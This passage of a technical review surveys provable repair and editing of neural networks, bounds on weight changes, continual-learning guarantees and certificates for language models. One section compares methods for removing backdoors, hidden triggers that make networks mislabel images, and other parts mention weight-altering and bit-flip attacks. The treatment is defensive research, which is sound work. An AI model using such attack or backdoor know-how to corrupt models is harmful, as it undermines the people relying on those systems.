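For the edit at 1.5, this is about 0.25 at x = 2, which has a similar row, and 0.03 at x = 0.5. If a · b is zero for every preserved row, the smallest weight change has no side effects on those inputs, and the two programs agree. They also agree when the edit's requirements leave only one possible Δ.

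*Catastrophic Forgetting is Low-Rank* (2026) uses a many-input version of this formula to predict how training on a new task changes the outputs on an old one. On two standard series of image-classification tasks, the predicted and measured changes pointed in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity above 0.99. One to six directions accounted for 50% to 90% of the forgetting.

*Interference and Retention in Continual Learning* proves that if a network has learned a task perfectly and its loss is half the squared error, forgetting equals half the squared output change averaged over that task's inputs. The same weight change Δ can therefore ruin one task and leave another intact, and we cannot determine which from any measure of Δ alone.

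The drawback is that someone has to supply the inputs. Sotoudeh and Thakur point out that the original training data may be private, commercially sensitive or lost, and an engineer without suitable examples can still minimise the weight change. *Measuring and regularizing networks in function space* (Benjamin, Rolnick and Kording, 2018) found that a few hundred examples were enough to estimate the average output distance between two networks to within a few percent. However, an average over a sample cannot rule out a large change at an input outside it.

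### Evidence from training and repair

Benjamin and colleagues also compared weight distance with output distance while they trained an image classifier. For most of training, passes through the data that moved the weights further tended to change the outputs less. Between individual updates, the two distances were positively correlated late in training, but the correlation was weaker at first. Distance from the starting weights increased with output distance, though the ratio between them kept changing.

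They then trained a network on eight digit-recognition tasks in turn. To protect earlier tasks, they stored 1,024 examples and penalised any change in the network's outputs on them. This preserved performance on the first task better than retraining on the same examples did. It also did better than elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks, but worse than synaptic intelligence, which also penalises weight changes. Scaling the penalty on each weight by its importance evidently captures much of the output change that a plain norm misses.

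In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) tested which measures predict forgetting. They trained a small network on digits and pictures of clothing, continued training on the digits alone, and measured the accuracy lost on clothing. The L1 norm of the weight change explained 34% of the variation in forgetting, and two more refined weight measures explained 58% each. One measure of output change, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new predicted probabilities, explained 96%. But the Euclidean distance between the same probabilities explained only 56%, slightly less than the refined weight measures. Both output measures were computed on the digits, not the clothing.

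The relationship is looser in language models, where Shenfeld and colleagues found that the divergence explained 71% of the variation. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports a correlation of only 0.52 between divergence and lost performance across its models, methods and datasets.

In a more direct comparison, Zhou and Xie (2026), in *Fora*, trained the small language model Qwen3-1.7B on new tasks while trying to preserve old skills. They ran examples of the old skill through the model, found the main directions of each layer's inputs, and kept most of the weight change from acting on those directions. The examples needed no labels. After the model had learned to convert sentences into logical form, its perplexity on translation (a measure of prediction error) was 4.39, compared with 4.35 for the baseline. Protecting the directions in which the weight matrix is largest gave the same accuracy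 on the new task but a translation perplexity of 4.86, no better than ordinary training. Penalising the distance from the original weights also gave translation little protection. Although a language model is not piecewise linear, the result fits the theory, because the effect of ΔW on a layer depends on the inputs the layer receives.

The repair experiments are harder to interpret. In Sotoudeh and Thakur's photograph experiment, minimal repairs did much better or much worse than fine-tuning, depending on the layer. Fine-tuning also altered every layer, so the methods differed in more than the size of the change. Their aircraft experiment included a fairer comparison, with a modified fine-tuning that changed only one layer. In either of the last two layers, this modified fine-tuning corrected all 5,466 faulty test points, compared with 5,176 for the linear program, and made less than 1% of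 the previously correct points wrong. It did not guarantee repair, and failed on 10 to 50 of the points it was supposed to fix. But avoiding side effects evidently did not require finding the smallest possible change to the weights.

Fu and Li provide the main evidence against the idea that staying near the trained weights keeps the outputs close. When ten photographs were corrected, the minimal weight change to AlexNet's last layer reduced accuracy by 1.0 percentage point, compared with 0.6 points for REASSURE, which minimises the output change. For fifty photographs, the losses were 14.2 and 1.8 points. A small weight change may therefore be adequate for a few corrections but not for many. However, REASSURE also confines its patches to particular regions, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the objective. A cleaner test would solve both linear programs for the same layer and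 edits.

Even a small output change can alter a classifier's decision if its scores are close together. When Fu and Li repaired all 87 faulty regions of the small aircraft network, the weight-minimal repair changed the outputs by an average of 0.0014 on the training data, but accuracy fell from 97.9% to 85.6%. At least 12% of the inputs must have received a different advisory, and their outputs changed by an average of about 0.01 or less. To protect a classifier's decisions, the program should constrain the gap between the winning score and each other score at every preserved input, which is still a linear constraint on Δ.

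## 2023 to 2025: guaranteed repairs within the original architecture

Repairing a network by decoupling or patching makes it larger. In *Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, Tao and colleagues measured how much this slows the network. A small digit classifier took 0.2 seconds to process 10,000 images before decoupling and 0.35 seconds after. On a nine-layer classifier, REASSURE's 500 patches multiplied the number of parameters by 2,117, and the repaired network took a minute to process a single image. Their own method, APRNN, keeps every layer and unit and changes only the parameters, so the repaired network runs as fast as before and existing verifiers can still check it.

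### One pattern for a whole polytope

APRNN changes the weights of one chosen layer, together with the biases of that layer and all later ones. The engineer lists the vertices of each input polytope and sets linear constraints on the network's outputs for all inputs in it. A single input counts as a polytope with one vertex.

For each polytope, APRNN picks a reference input, runs the original network on it and records which units are on. The linear program then requires every vertex to have this activation pattern under the new weights, which adds one sign constraint per vertex for each unit from the changed layer onward. Because the pattern is fixed in advance, all the conditions are linear in the unknown weights and biases.

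These constraints also make it safe to check only the vertices. Suppose the layers before the changed one act as a single affine function on the polytope. For any new weights, the input to each unit in the changed layer is then affine in x, so if it has the same sign at all the vertices, it has that sign throughout the polytope. No unit in that layer switches inside the polytope, so the layer is affine there, and the same argument applies to the next layer. The whole polytope therefore lies in one linear region of the repaired network, and output limits that hold at the vertices hold throughout it.

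Without the sign constraints, repairing a network only at the ends of an interval can leave violations between them. In one example, Tao and colleagues required an output between 0 and 0.4 for every input from 1.5 to 3 and repaired only the two ends. The outputs there became 0.35 and 0.4, but the output for an input of 2 was 0.532.

If the earlier layers are not linear across the polytope, APRNN first solves linear programs that make them linear there without limiting the output. A final program then imposes the output limits. Several layers can change, but each program changes the weights of only one, so unknowns are never multiplied together.

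The program minimises a combination of the weight change and the output change. It counts the output change only at the vertices being repaired, so at other inputs only the small size of the weight change limits the output change.

### The price of a single pattern

A repair cannot leave a bend inside the polytope, even if doing so would make the repair much smaller. This restriction can matter a lot, as it does for the network N(x) = −ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1), whose output should again stay between −0.8 and −0.4 for every x from 0.5 to 1.5. The weights into the two hidden units and all the biases may change, and the program minimises only the L1 norm of those changes.

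| Condition on the repair | Smallest repair | L1 norm | Largest output change on [0,2] |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | First weight falls by 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Both units on throughout | Second unit's bias rises by 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| First unit on, second off | First weight falls by 0.6, second by 1/3, output bias by 0.2 | 1.13 | 0.4 |

The smallest repair keeps the bend at x = 1. Taking 1.5 as the reference forces the second unit to be on at 0.5 as well, and taking 0.5 forces it to be off at 1.5. Splitting the interval at 1 and giving each half its own pattern recovers the repair of 0.2, but requires knowing where the network bends. The last column shows that the repair with an L1 norm of 1.13 never moves an output by more than the repair of 0.2 does.

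If the linear program has no solution, a different choice of reference may still give one. For a list of single inputs, this choice gives APRNN an advantage over the decoupled method, whose regions cannot move. The decoupled method also cannot repair the earlier case of the inputs 2.5, 3 and 3.5, because no single affine function can meet their requirements. APRNN can repair it by using 1.5 as the reference for 2.5, which moves 2.5 into a different region from the other two inputs.

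The method takes time polynomial in the number of vertices, but a box in d dimensions has 2^d vertices. When Tao and colleagues let 16 pixels of an image vary independently, the box had 65,536 vertices and the repair took 13,193 seconds, more than three and a half hours. A box over all 784 pixels would have 2^784 vertices, far too many for the method to process.

Imposing a pattern can also cause a large drawdown with some activation functions. Hardswish outputs zero for inputs below −3, returns inputs above 3 unchanged, and is curved in between. APRNN has to move the input of every affected unit out of the curved part, whether or not that unit contributed to the error. Repairing a three-layer Hardswish network on 100 foggy digits caused a drawdown of 25.3 percentage points.

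### Digits, photographs and aircraft

APRNN did much less damage with ReLU networks. Tao and colleagues repaired three networks that classify digits, using 100 foggy images for each. The table gives drawdown on clear digits and generalisation to 9,000 other foggy ones, both in percentage points, and the repair time.

| Network | APRNN | Decoupled method | REASSURE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 layers, width 100 | 1.3 / 31.5 / 5 s | 2.1 / 23.3 / 187 s | 0 / 0 / 490 s |
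| 9 layers, width 100 | 2.7 / 19.1 / 92 s | 9.6 / 9.2 / 11 s | 0 / 0 / 1,503 s |
| 9 layers, width 200 | 1.4 / 24.7 / 372 s | 3.9 / 6.6 / 15 s | 0 / 0 / 15,356 s |

The middle row is the fairest comparison with the decoupled method, because both methods changed the same layer. In the other rows they changed different layers, which could account for part of the gap. Tao and colleagues credit some of APRNN's quality to its freedom to change biases in later layers. They also tried a lookup table that stores the 100 images with their correct labels. It matched REASSURE's zero drawdown and zero generalisation, and took under a second to build.

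APRNN could also repair two large image classifiers trained on ImageNet, ResNet152 (60 million parameters) and VGG19 (144 million), for which the decoupled method ran out of memory. Correcting 50 foggy photographs took 30 to 45 minutes. Accuracy on 50,000 ordinary photographs fell by 1.3 points for ResNet152 and 0.02 points for VGG19. Accuracy on foggy images rose by 19 and 23 points, respectively, but these images were the same 50 photographs with thinner or thicker fog, so the gain may not extend to new scenes.

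To test polytopes, Tao and colleagues rotated each of five foggy images of the digit 8 to seven angles and required the network to label every weighted average of the seven rotated images "8". The repair took 59 seconds and caused no drawdown. The guarantee does not cover the angles in between, because averaging the images blends them and does not produce the digit at an intermediate angle. Accuracy at those angles still rose from 36% to 99%. The decoupled method, which could cover only two-dimensional slices of the polytopes, took 3,834 seconds and did almost as well.

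The aircraft experiments used one of the ACAS Xu networks. APRNN repaired 24 five-dimensional boxes in 56 seconds and corrected all 169,625 faulty test points outside them. The decoupled method cannot handle five-dimensional polytopes, so it used 1,368 sampled points instead. It took 848 seconds and corrected 92.6% of the test points. But its drawdown was slightly lower, with 0.45% of previously safe points becoming unsafe, compared with 0.60% for APRNN.

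Tao and colleagues then divided the entire input space covered by five safety rules into 27,600 simplices, the five-dimensional counterparts of triangles. APRNN repaired the network on all of them in 102 seconds, and the repaired network provably obeys all five rules. But the rules allow many different advisories, and Tao and colleagues did not report how many the repair changed.

### Bounds with the weights left unknown

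*Provable Editing of Deep Neural Networks using Parametric Linear Relaxation* (Tao and Thakur, 2024) presents PREPARED, a method that avoids listing vertices by replacing the imposed pattern with upper and lower bounds on every unit. Verifiers routinely compute such bounds for fixed weights, but PREPARED's bounds must remain valid for whatever weights the solver chooses.

Take a box of inputs in which x lies between l and u, and let w be an unknown weight. The largest value of wx is either wl or wu, depending on the sign of w, which nobody knows in advance. But the two inequalities

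p ≥ wl and p ≥ wu

make p a valid upper bound in both cases, and they are linear because l and u are known numbers. Reversing them gives a lower bound. Adding up the bounds for all the inputs to a unit, plus its bias, gives an upper bound U and a lower bound L on what the unit receives.

The constraints p ≥ U and p ≥ 0 exactly express that p is an upper bound on the unit's output. An exact lower bound would have to be "at most L or at most 0", but a linear program cannot express "or". PREPARED instead uses cL, where c is a constant between 0 and 1 that it fixes beforehand. This lower bound is always valid, but it is sometimes lower than necessary.

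In the next layer, the bounds on the inputs are unknowns, so multiplying them by unknown weights would make the problem nonlinear. PREPARED therefore keeps those weights fixed and lets only the biases change. The linear program requires the output bounds to lie within the permitted limits and minimises the weight change. For a layer with m inputs and n units, the bounds require 4mn + 2n constraints, or about 314,000 for 784 pixels and 100 units. This number does not depend on how many vertices the box has.

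Any solution is a correct repair, because the true outputs always lie within the bounds. It need not be the smallest repair, because the bounds can be wider than the true range. In the small network, when x is between 0.5 and 1.5, the first unit outputs between 0.5 and 1.5 and the second between 0 and 0.5. The bounds on N are therefore −1.5 and 0, although N stays between −1 and −0.5. The lower bound is too low because it combines the first unit's highest output, which occurs at x = 1.5, with the second unit's lowest, which occurs only up to x = 1.

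With c = 1 for the first unit and c = 0 for the second, the smallest repair that these bounds can certify has an L1 norm of 1.13, more than five times the true minimum. It is the same repair as with the second unit switched off. Splitting the interval at 1 does not recover the repair of 0.2 this time. On the right half, that repair gives outputs between −0.8 and −0.7, but the bounds are −1.2 and −0.3. Narrower pieces tighten the bounds but make the linear program larger. Because its bounds can be loose, PREPARED can fail to find a repair when one exists.

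### How much accuracy PREPARED preserved

Tao and Thakur tested PREPARED on 423 problems from the 2022 edition of an annual competition for verifiers, each consisting of a network and a rule that it broke. PREPARED solved all of them, in at most 45 seconds each. The alternatives, APRNN and DL2, had ten minutes per problem and a verifier to confirm success. APRNN solved 117, and DL2, which trains the network with a penalty for breaking the rule, solved 185. When a network had to satisfy all of its rules at once, PREPARED solved 62 of 66 problems. The competition supplies no data for measuring accuracy, so these results don't measure side effects.

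The goal of one test on image classifiers was to make 50 misclassified foggy images robust, meaning that the network must label them correctly even if every pixel changes slightly. SABR and STAPS are training methods designed for robustness. The original accuracy was 79.2% on CIFAR-10 and 28.9% on TinyImageNet, two standard collections of small pictures.

| Method | CIFAR-10: robust images | Accuracy | Time | TinyImageNet: robust images | Accuracy | Time |
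|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PREPARED | 50 | 75.3% | 88 s | 50 | 28.2% | 663 s |
| APRNN | 5 | 79.0% | 20 s | 12 | 28.8% | 417 s |
| DL2 | 50 | 73.6% | 4,780 s | 47 | 22.8% | 14,400 s |
| SABR | 50 | 57.1% | 38 s | 50 | 20.2% | 230 s |
| STAPS | 50 | 57.4% | 15 s | 50 | 20.8% | 112 s |

Among the methods that made all 50 images robust, PREPARED lost the least accuracy on both collections. This is some evidence that minimising the weight change helps, although the methods also differ in other ways. The training methods did better on the same images with other amounts of fog. On TinyImageNet, they classified at least 190 of 200 such images correctly, compared with 149 for PREPARED.

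PREPARED can restrict its changes to the last few layers, which keeps the linear program small enough for BERT, a 12-layer language model. Tao and Thakur used it to make BERT's classification of 66 sentences as positive or negative provably robust to tiny changes in the input numbers. Accuracy fell from 84.1% to 83.5%.

Related work from the same group covers other models and requirements. *Provable Repair of Vision Transformers* (Nawas, Tao and Thakur) shows how to repair a transformer so that it is guaranteed to label a chosen set of images correctly. *Provable Gradient Editing of Deep Neural Networks* (Tao and Thakur, 2025) limits a network's derivatives instead of its outputs, and includes tests on the language models Llama 3 and Qwen 3.

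### Guarantees without a minimal weight change

A verifier can also guarantee a repair that comes from ordinary training. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Network Defects by Preimage Synthesis*, change the early layers of a network and leave the last ones unchanged. They first look for a small box of inputs to the last layers on which those layers provably give the right answer. They then train the early layers until they map the faulty input into the box. For a continuous set of inputs, the program finds a bad violation, repairs it, divides the set and repeats. It returns a network only when a verifier has confirmed the whole set, and it fails once there are more than 10,000 pieces. The procedure does not minimise the weight change.

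Ma and colleagues compared their method with APRNN and the decoupled method on networks with a backdoor, a hidden flaw that makes a network mislabel any image containing a certain trigger. Each repair had to correct 50 such images. The table shows accuracy on normal images for three of the 24 combinations of network, dataset and attack in the main comparison.

| Network and images | Before repair | Decoupled method | APRNN | Ma and colleagues |
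|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, house numbers | 95.9% | 94.6% | 94.4% | 94.9% |
| ResNet18, traffic signs | 98.5% | 62.0% | 58.5% | 97.2% |
| VGG11, traffic signs | 97.6% | 8.4% | 5.4% | 96.7% |

All three methods corrected all 50 images in each of these cases. The two that keep the weight change small sometimes did almost no harm and sometimes ruined the network. Ma and colleagues attribute the damage to restricting repairs to the last few layers, which forces large changes there. That explanation fits the results, but Ma and colleagues were promoting their own method and configured the competing ones themselves. In Sotoudeh and Thakur's photograph experiment, the drawdown ranged from 5 to 59 points depending only on which layer was repaired.

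The results were less extreme for blurred, foggy and otherwise corrupted digits. Averaged over 15 kinds of corruption and several networks, accuracy on clean digits fell by 9.0 points with APRNN, 10.4 with the decoupled method and 1.8 with the training method. REASSURE again caused no loss of accuracy but barely generalised. APRNN's loss was several times what Tao and colleagues had found on fog alone.

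The two groups also report different results for polytopes. With 16 varying pixels, Tao and colleagues measured a drawdown of less than 0.5 points for APRNN, while Ma and colleagues measured losses of up to 20 points on a network of the same size. On 36 aircraft networks that broke one safety rule, Ma and colleagues' method repaired all 36 and APRNN repaired eight. One of APRNN's 28 failures was on a network that Tao and colleagues had repaired for five rules at once. Tao and colleagues had divided the input space into 27,600 pieces and Ma and colleagues into just over 500, so the coarser division may explain the failure.

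*Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) presents ProF, which applies verified training to discrimination. ProF starts from a person whom the network treats unfairly and considers a set of similar cases, such as the same person with a different sex or age. Interval arithmetic bounds the network's outputs over the entire set, and training uses these bounds to make the outputs agree. The intervals cover the inputs, and the weights are known numbers at every step. The improvement in fairness carried over to as much as 95.9% of full datasets and 93.2% of the whole input space.

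You et al. compared 16 repair methods, including REASSURE but not APRNN. None was the best at correcting errors while also improving accuracy and preserving robustness, fairness and backward compatibility. Backward compatibility is measured by the share of previously correct inputs that a repair makes wrong, which can show damage that drawdown does not. For example, a repair that makes 100 correctly classified images wrong and corrects 100 others has a drawdown of zero, even though it changes the labels of 200 images.

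## 2020 to 2026: bounds when weights in every layer may change

The repair methods described so far solve for the weights of one layer at a time. Ordinary training changes every layer at once, so guaranteeing a limit on its side effects requires a bound that covers simultaneous changes to all layers. Such bounds are quick to compute, but they usually become much looser as the number of layers grows.

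### Products of unknown weights

Take a single hidden unit with input x = 1, an incoming weight w1 and an outgoing weight w2. Both weights are 1, and each may change by up to 0.1. Since w1 stays positive, the output is

w2 · ReLU(w1 · x) = w1 w2

and it ranges from 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 to 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21. In terms of the changes Δ1 and Δ2, the output is 1 + Δ1 + Δ2 + Δ1Δ2. A linear program can handle everything except the last term. Without that term the range is 0.8 to 1.2, so the upper limit is too low by 0.01, even though no unit has switched.

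The error grows with depth. For ten such weights in a row, the largest possible output is 1.1^10, or about 2.59, while the linear estimate is 2. An upper limit on damage must never be too low, so a sound method has to account for the products.

### Interval propagation

The simplest way is interval arithmetic, which the integer programs described earlier use to limit the inputs of their units. It has three rules:

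- To add [a, b] and [c, d], add the lower ends and the upper ends.
- To multiply them, compute ac, ad, bc and bd, and take the smallest and the largest.
- To apply a ReLU, apply it to both ends.

In the running example N(x) = −ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1), let all four weights and the second unit's bias change by up to 0.1. At x = 1.5 the first unit outputs between 1.35 and 1.65 and the second between 0.25 and 0.75. The output weights lie in [−1.1, −0.9] and [0.9, 1.1], so N(1.5) lies between −1.59 and −0.39. The linear estimate is −1.6 to −0.4, and its upper end is again too low.

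The interval is exact here because the calculation uses each weight only once. In a deeper network, one hidden unit usually feeds several others, and their paths meet again later. Suppose a unit outputs h, between 0.9 and 1.1, and the next layer passes h to the output along two paths with weights 1 and −1. The output is h − h, which is always 0. Interval arithmetic subtracts [0.9, 1.1] from [0.9, 1.1] and gets −0.2 to 0.2, because it treats the two copies of h as independent, so that one can be 0.9 while the other is 1.1. Each further layer can add errors of this kind and enlarge the existing ones.

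The same rules also work when the inputs are intervals. *Certified Uncertainty Propagation in One-Shot Federated Bayesian Models via Posterior Event Transport* (2026) uses them to test a box of weights against a set of inputs. A box passes if the lowest possible score of the desired class exceeds the highest possible score of every other class by a chosen margin.

### Replacing each ReLU with two lines

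In 2020, Weng, Zhao and colleagues, in *Towards Certificated Model Robustness Against Weight Perturbations*, computed limits on weight changes within which a classifier provably keeps its label for a given image. They adapted linear relaxation, which verifiers already used for changes in the input.

1. Compute a lower limit l and an upper limit u on the input to each unit from the changed layer onward.
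2. Leave a unit as it is if it cannot switch. Otherwise, enclose its ReLU between two parallel lines with slope u/(u − l). The lower line passes through zero, and the upper one meets the ReLU at l and u.
3. Work back from a score to the changed weights. To get an upper bound, use a unit's upper line if its effect on the score is positive and its lower line if the effect is negative. To get a lower bound, do the opposite.
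4. The result is a linear function of the changed weights, so a formula gives its extreme value for any budget ε. Search for the largest ε at which the right class's lowest score still exceeds every other class's highest score.

At x = 0.75 with ε = 0.3, one unit in the running example may switch, with an input between −0.775 and 0.275. The lines bounding its ReLU have a slope of about 0.26, and linear relaxation bounds the output change between −0.43 and 0.5. The true range is −0.225 to 0.5. The lower bound is too low because the lower line falls below zero, which a ReLU never does. Interval propagation gives the exact range here. Linear relaxation does better when paths share a unit, because it adds up the coefficients of h before applying the range of h. For example, it reduces h − h to (1 − 1)h = 0.

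If two layers change, the score is no longer linear in the unknown weights. Weng and colleagues then use the linear bounds up to the second changed layer and interval arithmetic from there on. For the product w1 w2 above, their formula gives 0.79 to 1.21, slightly wider than the exact range.

They tested the method on ten-layer classifiers. For comparison, they used an attack that alters weights so that the network mislabels certain images but labels most others as before. The table shows the certified budget for each of the last four layers and the largest change the attack made to any weight in that layer.

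| Layer | Digits: certified budget | Digits: attack | CIFAR-10: certified budget | CIFAR-10: attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (last) | 0.0083 | 0.073 | 0.027 | 0.15 |
| 9 | 0.0003 | 0.052 | 0.0007 | 0.056 |
| 8 | 0.000026 | 0.048 | 0.00005 | 0.04 |
| 7 | 0.000002 | 0.042 | 0.000004 | 0.036 |

The certified budget three layers before the end of the digit classifier is about 4,000 times smaller than in the last layer, while the change the attack needed is only about 40% smaller. Weng and colleagues conclude that earlier layers are more vulnerable, but they also explain that the linear bounds loosen as they pass through more layers. This loosening probably accounts for most of the drop in the certified budget. The attack results cannot confirm this, because the attack had to meet several goals at once and a smaller harmful change may exist. The true limit in layer 7 could be anywhere between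 0.000002 and 0.042.

Step 4 adds to the looseness by bounding the two scores separately instead of bounding the gap between them.

The budgets were still a useful guide for rounding weights to a few bits, which saves memory. In an eight-layer classifier of house numbers, limiting how far rounding could move the weights raised test accuracy by about 10%. In a six-layer classifier, accuracy was 83.4% with the tightest limit and 76.1% with a limit ten times the largest certified budget.

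### Adding up the layers

*Formalizing Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations* (Tsai, Hsu and colleagues, 2021) directly bounds the difference between two scores when every layer may change. To understand the bound, imagine changing the layers one at a time, starting with the first. The earlier one-layer bound for any activation pattern applies to each step, so the total change is at most the sum of these one-layer bounds.

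That bound differs in two ways for a hidden layer. The layer's input is calculated with every earlier weight raised by its own budget, and the factor for the output layer is the sum of the absolute differences between the two scores' weights. The output layer contributes 2ε times the sum of its inputs, because the weights of both scores can change.

For a chain of three weights that are all 1, with a budget of 0.1 each and a single output, the contributions are 0.1, 0.11 and 0.121. They add up to 0.331, which equals 1.1³ − 1, so the bound fully includes the products of changes. In a real network, positive and negative weights partly cancel, but taking absolute values discards this cancellation in every layer except the last. The bound contains the same product of layer norms that makes the sensitivity constant of a deep network so large.

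Tsai and colleagues also trained networks with a penalty on high values of the bound. They trained a four-layer digit classifier this way and attacked its weights with various budgets. Its accuracy under attack, averaged over these budgets, was about twice that of a normally trained network. When they rounded the weights to two bits, its accuracy fell by a third as much as the normally trained network's. A bound that is too loose to certify much can evidently still help train networks to tolerate weight changes.

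Later methods keep more information about shared units. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) extends linear relaxation to networks in which every weight and bias is an interval. In step 3, the choice between the upper and lower line depends on the sign of a weight. If the weight's interval includes zero, the sign is unknown, so the method has to allow for both. Keeping information about shared units can still tighten the bounds. Suppose the two weights in the h − h example also vary by 0.1. The output is then (w − v)h, where w and v lie between 0.9 and 1.1, so it can reach at most 0.2 × 1.1 = 0.22 in either direction. Interval arithmetic gives ±0.4, while combining the coefficients before multiplying by the range of h gives ±0.22.

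*Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (2025) covers a narrower case, in which an attacker changes particular weights by flipping bits in a computer's memory. The method treats an attacked weight as an interval, keeps the other weights fixed and uses ordinary linear bounds for the rest of the network. PREPARED, the repair method from 2024, instead lets a solver choose the weights, but it allows only biases to change after the first edited layer.

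### Certifying a region of weights in advance

An engineer can use a bound for a single budget to tell whether that budget is safe. Researchers next proposed finding a whole region of safe weights after training and keeping the weights inside it during all later training.

*Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints* (Wołczyk, Piczak and colleagues, 2022) did this for networks that learn several tasks in turn. Its method, InterContiNet, gives each weight a centre and a radius, so the permitted weights form a box. For each task, it first trains the centres in the usual way, keeping them inside the previous task's box. It then sets the radii as large as that box allows and shrinks them until the new box is safe. Because each box lies inside all the earlier ones, every guarantee remains valid.

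The program uses interval propagation to find the lowest possible score of the right class and the highest possible score of each other class, to decide whether a box is safe. If the right class's lowest score is above every other class's highest score, the network labels that training image correctly for all weights in the box. The program shrinks the radii until the share of such images reaches a set fraction of the current accuracy. For example, one network had 95.3% accuracy on its first task, sorting pictures of clothing. With the fraction set at 95%, its accuracy on that task's training images cannot fall below about 90.5%. With the fraction set at 5%, the guaranteed accuracy is below 5%, but the measured accuracy stayed above 90% throughout training.

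The table compares average accuracy on five tasks after the network had learned all of them. Elastic weight consolidation penalises changes to important weights. Learning without forgetting penalises changes in the network's outputs on the new task's images. "Task given" means the network is told which task an image belongs to.

| Method | Digits, task given | Digits, task not given | CIFAR-10, task given |
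|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 96.3% | 19.0% | 64.7% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 97.0% | 18.9% | 67.3% |
| Learning without forgetting | 97.0% | 49.4% | 93.0% |
| InterContiNet | 98.9% | 40.7% | 72.6% |

InterContiNet matched or beat elastic weight consolidation in all three columns, and it comes with a guarantee. Learning without forgetting has no guarantee, but it did far better on CIFAR-10 and much better in a longer test with 20 tasks. Wołczyk and colleagues suggest that penalising changes in the outputs suits these problems better than constraining the weights, which agrees with most of the evidence on forgetting in the earlier section.

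The guarantee covers only the training images. It also excludes networks with batch normalisation, a common component that rescales each unit's values using running averages, because nobody knows in advance how those averages will change. Each new task can only shrink the box, so after a long series of tasks the box may be too small for the network to learn anything new.

### Making the region as large as possible

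In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) look for the largest safe region, not just any safe region. They define a locally invariant domain as a connected set of weight settings that contains the trained weights and on which the expected value of a chosen error measure is at most δ. In their experiments, this measure is one minus the accuracy on the original task. The trained weights alone form such a domain if they meet the limit, but that domain permits no change.

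Finding the largest domain of any shape is intractable, so the program restricts the search to boxes and uses interval propagation to bound the error. It maximises

size of the box + λ × (δ − upper bound on the error)

where λ is a nonnegative multiplier. The program alternates between two steps. One adjusts the ends of every interval to increase this quantity, and the other raises λ if the error bound exceeds δ and lowers it otherwise. A large λ makes an unsafe box unattractive, so the box grows until the error bound stops it. Accuracy jumps whenever a label changes, which makes it unsuitable for gradual adjustment, so the search uses the average probability of the right class instead. A final check then computes the guaranteed accuracy of the finished box.

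Once the box exists, the engineer can train the network on any data with any algorithm. A program then moves each weight that has left its interval back to the nearest end. For example, if the interval is [0.4, 0.7] and training changes the weight to 0.9, the program sets it to 0.7. If there are several old tasks, the program uses the overlap of their boxes.

The remaining step is to get from a finite sample to new inputs. Suppose the sample has N examples, and let p be the share that the network labels correctly for every weight setting in the box. By a standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, with probability at least 1 − β the expected accuracy anywhere in the box is at least

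p − √(ln(1/β) / 2N)

With 1,000 examples and 95% confidence, the correction is 3.9 percentage points, so p = 90% guarantees at least 86.1% on future inputs. With 10,000 examples, the correction is 1.2 points. The inequality applies to the entire box at once because p already assumes the worst weights for each example. For the inequality to hold, the examples must be drawn independently from the same source as future inputs and must not have influenced the network's training or the choice of box.

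A large box may not be useful for learning later tasks. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues found that the search tends to widen the intervals of weights that hardly affect the output, while weights needed for the next task stay almost fixed. They therefore save several boxes during the search, and the best ones for later learning appear early. They measured this problem on digits split into five pairs, where the network had to tell all the digits apart. With the standard box, the network reached only 20% accuracy on the second pair. When they used a small sample of the second pair to choose which weights to free, and froze the other 82.5%, accuracy rose to 73%. Without such a sample, the best result was 39%. These figures are all averages over runs whose results varied widely.

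In their experiments with larger models, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues changed only the last layer after the first task. For CIFAR-10, they trained all of ResNet18 on the first task and only its final layer on the later ones. They also used fixed language models from OpenAI, Alibaba and other companies to convert text into lists of numbers, and trained a single linear layer on top to recognise hate speech. They certified a box for that layer using one collection of comments, then trained the layer on five others. Every combination of model and collection had a non-trivial guarantee for the original comments, often with only a small loss of accuracy on the new ones.

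These tests involve a single linear layer, which contains no products of unknown weights, so they avoid the difficulty of several changing layers. Interval propagation gives the exact range of each score in such a layer. In deeper networks, the bounds are looser for early layers, so the intervals for those layers become very narrow. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues warn that those layers may be effectively frozen.

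The guarantee covers average accuracy on a task, not how close the outputs stay. For any network inside the box, the scores for an image can change by any amount as long as the correct class still has the highest score. On images that the certificate does not count, the label can change too. An engineer who wants the outputs to stay close could use the same search with a different measure of error, such as the largest change in any score, but would probably get a smaller box.

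*Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker, 2026) comes closer to this. It bounds the set of weights that training could produce if one training example were different, then bounds how much the loss on an input could differ between two weight settings in that set. From this it derives a limit on how much worse a network does on new data than on its training data. In tests that include single layers on top of large language models, its limits are orders of magnitude tighter than those of other sound computational methods.

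### Certificates for language models

Andric (2025), in *BlockCert*, measures output changes directly, but only on a fixed list of prompts. A transformer is a chain of blocks, and BlockCert compares each original block with a replacement. It records the largest difference between their outputs on the prompts in a certificate that anyone can check by running the calculation again. A theorem, which Andric proved in the proof checker Lean, combines the differences. If block i differs by at most ε_i, and block i never increases the distance between two inputs by more than a factor L_i, then the final outputs of n blocks differ by at most

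ε_1 L_2 L_3 … L_n + ε_2 L_3 … L_n + … + ε_n

This is the same sum over layers as in the bound of Tsai and colleagues, with one constant per block.

Andric applied the method to GPT-2 small, TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters) and three blocks of Llama 3.2 (3 billion). The replacement blocks had the same weights as the originals, so their outputs differed only through small numerical errors. On ten varied prompts, the largest difference anywhere in TinyLlama was about 2.13. The theorem's limit is far higher. L_i is between 160,000 and 600,000 for the five TinyLlama blocks Andric lists, and if the other 17 are similar, the formula multiplies an error in the first block by more than 10^100.

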